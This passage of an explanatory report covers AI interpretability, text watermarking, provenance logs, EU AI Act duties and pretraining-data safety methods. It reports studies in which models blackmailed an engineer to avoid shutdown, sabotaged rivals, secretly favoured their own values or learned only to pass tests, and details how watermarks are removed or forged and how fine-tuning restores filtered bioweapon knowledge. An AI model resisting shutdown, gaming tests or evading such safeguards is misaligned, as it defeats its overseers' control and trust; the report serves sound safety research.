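| Coverage | Concepts account for enough of the prediction | 87.6% of the total size of the contributions |

Validity was a problem at first. Near the end of pretraining, Guide Labs tried to steer the model toward randomly chosen concepts, and about a third of the less common ones never became active, however strong the steering. The model had not yet been trained with such edits. After it was, a score for how clearly the requested concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, but control was still imprecise.

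The 87.6% coverage figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it would be the same even if nearly everything passed through the discovered ones, which start out unlabeled and are much harder for an auditor to check. The residual seems less worrying, since removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to the announcement. Still, Guide Labs kept it because small test models trained without a residual lost too much ability.

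The evidence on interpretation is the weakest. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters scored Guide Labs' machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted words typical of each concept, against 3.50 for names written by other people. This shows that the labels make sense to people, but it did not test the trained model. The 3.77 in the table comes from an AI judge that compared each label with the tokens its concept promotes most. A "sports" concept that promoted "football" and "goal" would score well even if it also carried information about gender.

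During pretraining, Guide Labs guarded against leakage by replacing the model's concept scores with the true labels, which cannot carry hidden information. It did this every time at first, then gradually reduced the rate to half. It phased out the replacement during the last 150 billion tokens of training so that the model would learn to rely on its own scores. This was necessary for practical use, but it also removed the protection against leakage. A better test would be to train a model with a known hidden rule, such as the lender's use of ethnicity, and check whether the concept scores reveal it.

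No independent test of Steerling's faithfulness appears to have been published. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer, but presents the model's guaranteed transparency as a claim. The weights are public, so outside researchers could run such a test.

PRISM has the same limitation, since its prototypes are also at the output. Ley and colleagues propose adding prototypes to the earlier layers so that a user could ask why a particular output prototype became active. Weight-sparse transformers, small versions of which researchers at OpenAI described in 2025, offer another way to examine those layers. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each part of the network connects to only a few others, and researchers can try to follow a computation from the input to the answer. This makes the mechanism easier to follow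 but does not by itself identify the training data behind it.

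## Marking outputs and keeping records of how they were produced

Someone who finds a wrong drug dose in a leaflet may want to know whether a chatbot wrote it, and which one, before asking what training data contributed to the error. They can find out from a mark in the text itself or from a record made when the model produced it. A record can hold far more detail than a mark, such as the model's version and the time, but it stays with whoever keeps it instead of travelling with the text.

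### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known text watermarking scheme in 2023, and *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes it compactly. The developer picks a secret key. Before each new token, a function combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to put a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a "green list". The list looks random to anyone without the key, but the holder of the key can rebuild it.

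The sampling code then adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% probability, only "grey" is green, and $\delta$ is 2. The probability of "grey" rises to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. The green list depends on the preceding phrase, so "overcast" may get the bonus elsewhere, and neither word becomes noticeably more common overall.

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the list at each of the $T$ positions and counts the green tokens, $G$. Unmarked text contains about $\gamma T$ of them by luck, and the z-score measures how far the count exceeds that:

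$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With 130 green tokens out of 200 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the z-score is $(130 - 100)/\sqrt{50} \approx 4.2$. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. The same 65% share is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. With 40 tokens, the z-score is only 1.9, which about one unmarked text in 35 would reach.

### SynthID-Text and its trial on Gemini

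The green-list bonus distorts the model's probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, changes only the source of the randomness used to pick among words. It draws several candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, every candidate gets a score computed from the key and the preceding words, in the simplest case 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

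Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are again equally likely and score 1 and 0. In a single match between two draws, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance of being chosen is 75%. After another phrase the scores may be reversed, and across many phrases each word's chance is still 50% overall. The detector averages the scores of the words in a text, and this average is about 0.5 if the text is unmarked.

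Google DeepMind tested text watermarking by serving watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for unmarked answers. Human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites both results in explaining why future Claude models will use a version of the method. The results are good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but they don't measure how well a detector works on text that people have edited.

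*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics still think any influence on word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The criticism is fair for the green-list bonus but weaker for SynthID-Text, which leaves the average probabilities unchanged. However, *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) warns that preserving the probabilities of a single answer gives a false sense of security, because people ask a model many questions. If the key and the preceding words are the same each time, the watermark shifts word choice in the same way, and repeated answers may be less varied than they should be.

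### False alarms, missed marks and forgeries

A watermark can be embedded only where the model has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". If a token has a probability of 99% and is not on the green list, adding a bonus of 2 to its rivals' logits still leaves it at about 93%, so the position carries almost no signal. Anthropic expects watermarks to be weaker in factual passages and code, and perhaps undetectable in human text that Claude has only proofread. The wrong drug dose is hard to watermark because a bare statement of a dose is short and leaves few choices of wording.

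The false alarm rate depends on the detector's threshold. Researchers often set it so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. At that rate, a university checking 50,000 essays written without AI would accuse 500 students. A threshold of 4.2 would bring the expected number of false accusations below one, but the detector would also miss more marked essays.

That calculation assumes that the writer has not been exposed to marked text. Song and Shahabi consider this assumption too narrow now that people read chatbots' output all the time, and a student who quotes a long marked passage will set off the detector without having done anything dishonest. Even a correct detection shows only that the model was probably involved. It can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited, and a person's own essay carries the mark if Claude translated it. A missing mark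 doesn't show that a human wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key.

Forgery is the opposite problem. Anyone who works out the green lists can put a company's mark on text that its model never produced. According to Song and Shahabi, no existing scheme prevents this when the forger has full access to the detector, and the limited protections that researchers have studied conflict with robustness. A mark robust enough to survive light editing also survives the deletion of "not" from "do not exceed two tablets", which leaves the company's watermark on dangerous advice.

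### What a perfect detector would do

Song and Shahabi start by imagining a ledger of every prompt and response in a model's history, to which entries can only be added. A fixed rule then decides whether a given text belongs to the model. The simplest rule accepts a text only if it appears word for word in a logged response, while a looser one also accepts near copies.

The ledger serves as the ground truth for defining a detector's errors. A false negative is a text that the ledger's rule attributes to the model but the detector misses, and a false positive is a text that the detector flags but the rule doesn't attribute to the model. A watermark is "faithful" if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of finding a text on which the detector and the ledger disagree. The attacker may query the original model, the marked model and the detector. A watermark is "undetectable"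 if no efficient attacker without the key can tell the marked model from the original.

Song and Shahabi show that a recent family of codes meets both conditions for a toy language model in which each bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Real language is much more predictable, which leaves less room for a mark. The rule for matching text against a ledger also needs care, because a ledger with billions of responses would contain "Thank you for your email", and exact matching would attribute that sentence to the company whenever anybody wrote it.

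A company could keep a record of its model's outputs, but it would have to store its customers' conversations. The record would also leave out anything other people generated by running the model on their own computers.

### Putting the mark into the parameters

The green-list and SynthID-Text marks exist only in the sampling code, which users of an open-weight model can replace. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the mark has to be in the parameters, and they tested how durable the marks made by existing methods are.

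One method, distillation, trains a model to imitate the probabilities of a watermarked version until it favours green tokens on its own. Another, GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the parameters and later checks whether a text shows a statistical trace of that noise. The table gives the share of marked texts that the detector caught on Llama 2 7B, with the threshold set so that 5% of unmarked texts are wrongly flagged. Each figure comes from 100 texts.

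| Change to the model | Distilled mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter | 98% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both marks nearly useless, even though nobody in these tests was trying to remove them. People compress, merge and fine-tune open models all the time.

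Marking the model earlier and for longer helps. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a watermark into GPT-2 in three ways, then fine-tuned each model for 2,500 steps. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of texts, detection rates were as follows:

| How the mark went in | After fine-tuning on maths | After fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens, pretrained model | 48% | 47% |
| 9 billion tokens, pretrained model | 81% | 63% |
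| 9 billion tokens, from random parameters | 91% | 57% |

The model trained from the start only on watermarked text kept its watermark best after specialised fine-tuning. None of the three models kept it well after fine-tuning on broad web text, and distilling billions of tokens into a large model would be expensive.

OpenStamp needs much less computing. It alters only the last matrix, $W$, which converts the final vector $h$ into logits. Adding an offset $\Delta W$ changes the logits from $Wh$ to $Wh + \Delta W h$, and the offset is a product of three matrices:

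$$\Delta W = GSP$$

$P$ maps $h$ into a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. $S$ uses this position to select from a fixed set of green lists, and $G$ adds the bonus to the tokens on the selected list. Because the list depends more on meaning than on exact wording, a paraphrase should tend to keep the same list.

Bakshi and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the marked texts and again allowed 1% false alarms. The detector caught 91% of the paraphrases from Llama 2 7B and 79% from Mistral 7B, against about 60% for a distilled mark on either model. Without $P$, the rate for Llama fell to 76%. Fine-tuning on a set of instructions left detection at 100% for news text but cut it to 70% for answers to instructions, and most people use a chatbot by giving it instructions. An older method detected 71% of those answers, but it depends on an added layer that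 anyone can delete.

Further training on 60 million tokens of web text also weakened the OpenStamp mark, though less than it weakened the others. That test used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices, and in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments full fine-tuning did far more damage than LoRA. An attacker could also discard the altered matrix and train a new one, but when Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 800 million tokens, the model's text was still far from fluent.

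OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original one. The developer therefore has to keep the original model's last matrix secret, and can't use the method on a model that is already public. The comparison also gives no z-score. Its typical value on unmarked text varies with who or what wrote the text, so a user can't convert a result into a reliable probability of a false alarm.

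*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) partly remedies the weakening of watermarks when models are merged. It trains the watermarked model against simulated merges with other models, which helps the watermark survive several merging algorithms, including ones not simulated in training.

### Signed credentials and linked logs

A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata. Software computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if any bit of the file does. It then signs the hash and a statement, such as "made with Claude", with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Anthropic attaches credentials to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs, following C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use.

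A valid credential proves that the holder of the signing key signed this exact file, but not that the credential's claims about the file are true. A missing credential proves nothing, because a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and plain text has no place to store one. Someone running a model at home could also extract a signing key stored with the software and use it to sign anything. Signatures add a trivial amount of data, with one common type taking up 64 bytes.

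Logs record events that may leave no file behind, such as a lender's refusal of a loan. To make later changes visible, the software computes a hash $h_n$ for each entry $e_n$ that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Suppose the lender's log contains 1,000 decisions and an employee alters number 400. Every hash from the 400th onward then comes out different. The employee could recompute all 601 in an instant, so for the log to be protected, someone outside the company must hold a recent hash to compare.

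With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the links add 32 bytes per entry, or 32 gigabytes for a billion entries. If the hashes form a tree instead of a chain, about 30 of them, less than a kilobyte, can prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion. Neither structure reveals entries that were false when the software wrote them or events that were never logged. Linked logs can also conflict with duties to delete personal data. A common solution is to combine each record with a random number before hashing it, link only the hashes, and keep the records themselves where staff can erase them.

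### Which model, which data, which run

A log entry that names "version 3" is useful only if someone can later find out what version 3 was. Developers can identify the parameters, training data and code by their hashes and number each training run. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends run numbers so that a developer can reconstruct the whole process that generated a model. But a lost dataset can't be recovered from its hash, and Hohensinner and colleagues note that data sources change over time and earlier versions may become inaccessible. Reproducing a particular answer also requires the prompt, sampling settings and random seed. Even then, a different chip may produce a different word because it rounds numbers differently.

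A hash of the parameters shows which file the company had, but not whether its servers used that file. The company could log its best model while serving a cheaper one. Two techniques address this problem.

The first is a zero-knowledge proof. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the parameters, much like a hash. With an answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those parameters produced the answer from the given prompt. A customer can check the proof without seeing the parameters. Producing the proof is slow. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, while an ordinary server completes the pass itself in well under a second. Proofs of training are further from practical use. Kaizen, also from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters.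 VaultGemma is 100 times as large, and even at that rate, its 100,000 training steps would take nearly three years to prove.

Hardware attestation is much faster. A chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which software it has loaded into protected memory, and that software can report the model's hash. In 2024 tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that no one has extracted the key.

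*Toward High-Assurance AI* surveys both approaches and concludes that neither is ready for production use at the scale of frontier models. A valid proof would also not show whether the model is any good; proofs about behaviour are a separate subject. For example, a company could rigorously prove that a particular model rejected a loan applicant even if that model was biased.

### What EU law requires in late 2026

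The EU's AI Act already requires marking but does not yet require logging. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so older systems must now comply too.

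The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to do so. It is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. For images, audio, video and formatted documents, signatories must generally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and it is compulsory above 200 tokens. Companies may also log outputs, but logging alone does not satisfy the Code.

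Signatories must offer a detector, generally free of charge. They may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. The restriction also keeps it from some people who might use it to forge marks. The Code encourages developers to add watermarks at the model level, but its definition of "model watermarking" includes marks added while the model runs, which a user of open weights can switch off.

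Article 12's logging requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, as Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) sets out.

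These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 12 does not mention signatures, linked hashes or proof of which model ran, so a lender could satisfy the article's wording with a log that its own staff can rewrite.

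## Choosing what a model learns during pretraining

To keep a model from explaining how to make a virus more infectious, a developer can remove the relevant documents from its pretraining data. This happens much earlier than logging, which can record the explanation only once the user has it. Removal works fairly well against specialist knowledge, which appears in only a small share of documents. It does much less to change behaviour, such as whether a model goes along with a harmful request, so researchers who want to shape behaviour have turned to rewriting and adding text.

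### How to build a filter

The developer must first define what the model should not know. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from WMDP, a benchmark whose biology section contains multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves, but they serve as a proxy because they cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need.

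O'Brien and colleagues next gathered labelled examples. They used papers collected for WMDP, of which 24,453 were on the unwanted subjects and 66,360 on general biology. Because web pages seldom read like scientific papers, they had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had another label about 75,000 ordinary web documents.

The filter has two stages, because searching for words takes far less computation than running a model on every document. A language model extracted technical terms from the unwanted papers, and the team kept 6,178 of them. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that the document is unwanted. Documents that score above a threshold set by the developer are removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so even a document scored at 2% is removed. This threshold removed 4.96%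 of the documents in the final stage of pretraining, while a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

Finally, the developer adds text to replace what was filtered out, so that the filtered and unfiltered models train on equal amounts. O'Brien and colleagues did this by repeating some of the remaining documents. In one version, they also put back documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

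### How much harmless text goes with it

Recall is the share of unwanted documents that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted. On a test set of 30,330 documents, the keyword list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. It flagged about 10,600 of the 10,809 unwanted documents, but also about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless ones.

Those figures do not apply to the web. More than a third of the test documents were unwanted, a far higher share than in ordinary text, which inflates the measured precision. But many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged, which made the test unusually hard.

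The real training data gives a better idea of how much harmless text is lost. The keyword list flagged 8.42% of about 410 million documents (some 35 million). When the team added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% (about 4 million). The classifier therefore scored roughly eight in nine of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than not. The published sample of the list includes "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so the keyword list alone could remove a news story about a Covid vaccine for using both terms.

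A developer who removes 98% of the unwanted documents from the training data may still leave enough to teach a large model a dangerous fact, and nobody knows how few documents that takes. Some training methods tolerate labelling that misses some of these documents by steering the unwanted knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can delete.

### What the filtered models did not know

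O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and amount of text, and varied only the filter. WMDP is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they presented each answer separately, measured the probability the model assigned to it, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

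The results, in per cent, were as follows. The last column averages four general benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
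| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but stayed 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. The filter in the last row removed less text than the keyword list alone and worked almost as well, which suggests that much of the discarded text could have been kept.

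The team reports no loss of unrelated abilities, and the averages support that. But each filter had only one training run, so small differences in this table are weak evidence. One filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 7 points at guessing the last word of a passage, and it is hard to see how removing virology could have caused that. A drop of 1.7 points on MMLU could be chance or a real loss of ability.

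### Putting the knowledge back

Circuit breaking, the unlearning method described earlier, did about as well as filtering when nobody tampered with the models, slightly better with the options shown and slightly worse with them hidden. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted papers, while unlearning withstood several hundred at best. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

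This is a large improvement over a low baseline. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the attacker's main constraint, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker would mainly need the expertise to choose the right papers.

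Putting the missing information in the prompt is much easier. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as the unfiltered one did, because they could still read and use information they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking helped here because it damages the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted most attacks better than models with only one of them. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a test with the abstracts supplied.

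When an open-weight model is connected to a search engine, filtering therefore withholds only the information an attacker can't look up. A company that runs its own model could benefit from this weakness by training the model without the filtered knowledge and giving trusted users access to a database that contains it.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the unwanted papers with wrong facts and added these versions to the final stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The false papers may have made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helps with guessing.

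### Anthropic's filter and a finer one

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier on synthetic documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge whether a document broke a written set of rules. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

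The filter failed when the team used the small model to flag documents and Claude to check them. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Claude had done so well. A developer who tested only the classifier would have picked the wrong filter.

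Filtering with the small model alone lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Since guessing scores 25%, the team describes this as a 33% reduction in the above-chance score. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 50% of that score when the answer options were shown and essentially all of it when they were hidden. Both results provide little evidence about today's leading models, because the unfiltered models in both studies had little knowledge of these subjects. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

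Removing a whole document because one paragraph is dangerous also discards harmless text. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, removes individual tokens instead. In tests that used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, this removed more of the unwanted ability than document filtering did for the same loss of related abilities. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Because this figure covers only what the model learned in pretraining, it does not show how quickly an attacker could teach it the rest.

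### Why filtering does not make a model polite

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining data works against precise knowledge but not against propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. Knowing how a virus spreads between mammals requires particular facts, whereas a model can learn to be rude from almost any part of the web. To test this idea, the researchers attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier project, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into obeying harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples.

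Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained the models for *Safety Pretraining*. They had reached a similar conclusion and tried to teach better behaviour instead. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using classifiers trained on 10,000 examples that a GPT-4 model had labelled. A language model then rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to add context. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard showing a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They used text that scored 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and short essays on the ethics of the same subjects.

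Finally, Maini and colleagues marked harmful passages during pretraining by inserting a special token at random places, at a rate of 5% of each passage's length. The model thus learned to predict the token near harmful content. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the token.

All the models then had the same kind of refusal training, after which nearly every attack failed. The differences appeared only once the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests as each kind of data was added:

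| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% |
| With refusals | 25.1% |
| With essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| With harm tokens | 8.4% |

The result in the second row is surprising. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful text it has never seen. This is plausible, but training on only the safest text also removes a good deal of ordinary material, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

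Timing mattered as well. When the team introduced the harm tokens only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics training. This is good evidence that pretraining can make a behaviour more durable than fine-tuning can, at least against accidental damage. It is weaker evidence of durability against a determined attacker, because the team did not fine-tune these models on harmful examples, and anyone who downloads the model can skip the search procedure that uses the tokens.

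### Changing how AI is portrayed

Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or overpower people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model told that it is an AI assistant behaves like the AIs in its training data. They started from O'Brien and colleagues' design and data, again with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained four versions. The first used ordinary web text. The second used text filtered by keyword to remove most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of documents. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a serious temptation, which they resisted in one version and gave in to in the other.

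The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from articles, so the textbook scenarios show whether the effect spreads. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant:

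| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The strongest result is the fall to 6% on scenarios that the documents did not cover. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker, because a model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% score may partly reflect random choice. Adding documents about misbehaving AI also had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

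The difference remained after all four models were post-trained on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI then chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, which would be unexpected if models simply came to behave like the AI described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has learned a clear representation of it. They also note that the safety examples in their post-training dealt mostly with misuse by people, and so were not aimed at these scenarios.

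The documents do not have to be included from the start. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before post-training gave a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing model, which takes much less compute.

Tice and colleagues call the loss of ability minor, and the average over seven benchmarks fell by only 2 to 4 points. But for the model trained with the documents throughout, scores fell from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning and from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. They could not afford to repeat the runs, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to chance. The scenarios are also far from real use. A model that picks the right option from a list of two might still behave badly over a long task with real tools.

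### A whole model on these lines

*JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues at JIUTIAN Research, 2026) aims to build safety into every stage of a large model. Its main idea for pretraining is to put labels before each text, giving details such as its source, date, subject and credibility. The labels supply context that the text may lack. For example, "The president announced a new policy yesterday" is ambiguous without a country and a date. A newer version adds notes on the text's reasoning and purpose. The loss ignores the label tokens, so the model learns to use the labels without learning to write them.

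Feng and colleagues also changed the training schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate gradually toward the end of training, but the team keeps it constant, saves copies of the model along the way, averages them with several different weightings and keeps the average that performs best on held-out data. They call this "high-certainty" pretraining, but the certainty concerns the stability of training, not what the model will do.

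Most of this describes aims. The labels are supposed to reduce fabrication, and the later safety training is supposed to embed limits in the model's decisions. Feng and colleagues claim state-of-the-art scores on both general and safety benchmarks. They also describe a system that distributes work among several models, which they say costs less than always using the largest one. They give the saving as more than 30% in the abstract and 42% in the introduction, but this is not evidence of safety. The benchmark scores can't show how much pretraining contributed, because the finished model has also been through safety post-training. The team has released a version with 35 billion parameters, so outsiders can at least test its behaviour.

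### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers cannot write a training document for every situation, so the value of these methods depends on how they affect a model's behavior in situations the documents don't cover. The most detailed evidence comes from training done after pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's work.

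Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. Training on a quite different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, matched the best of these results with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It also produced better results on a separate, broader assessment. Training on the test-like dilemmas had not improved scores on that assessment much, which suggests that it mostly taught the model to pass the test.

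In another experiment, closer to pretraining, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. In runs with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents also affect what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications.

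Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that generalize better than the obvious one but measured this on three kinds of dilemma and one automated assessment. They also warn that other situations could still bring out harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

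Both accounts concern models that had finished pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about dispositions learned earlier. In one direct test, Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on millions of documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more widely.

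## Storing capabilities in parts that can be removed

Filtering the training data limits the model for every user. A vaccine researcher gets no more help with virology than a stranger does, and a company that wants to serve both has to train a second model. A filtered model also still learns from any sensitive documents the filter misses. Gradient routing addresses both problems by letting the model learn the sensitive material but controlling which parameters learn it. The developer can then delete those parameters or enable them only for certain users.

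Ordinary training does not separate knowledge this neatly. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that disabling as few as five attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer) can cut performance on a skill such as mathematics by up to 60%. However, those heads cannot perform the skill without the rest of the network.

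### Controlling where a model learns

Every training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes text and the program computes the loss, and a backward pass, in which the program works back through the layers to find each parameter's gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, altered only the backward pass. Let $a$ be the output of one neuron, and let $m$ be a mask that the developer sets to 0 or 1 for each piece of text. The program replaces $a$ with

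$$a' = m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot \text{stop}(a)$$

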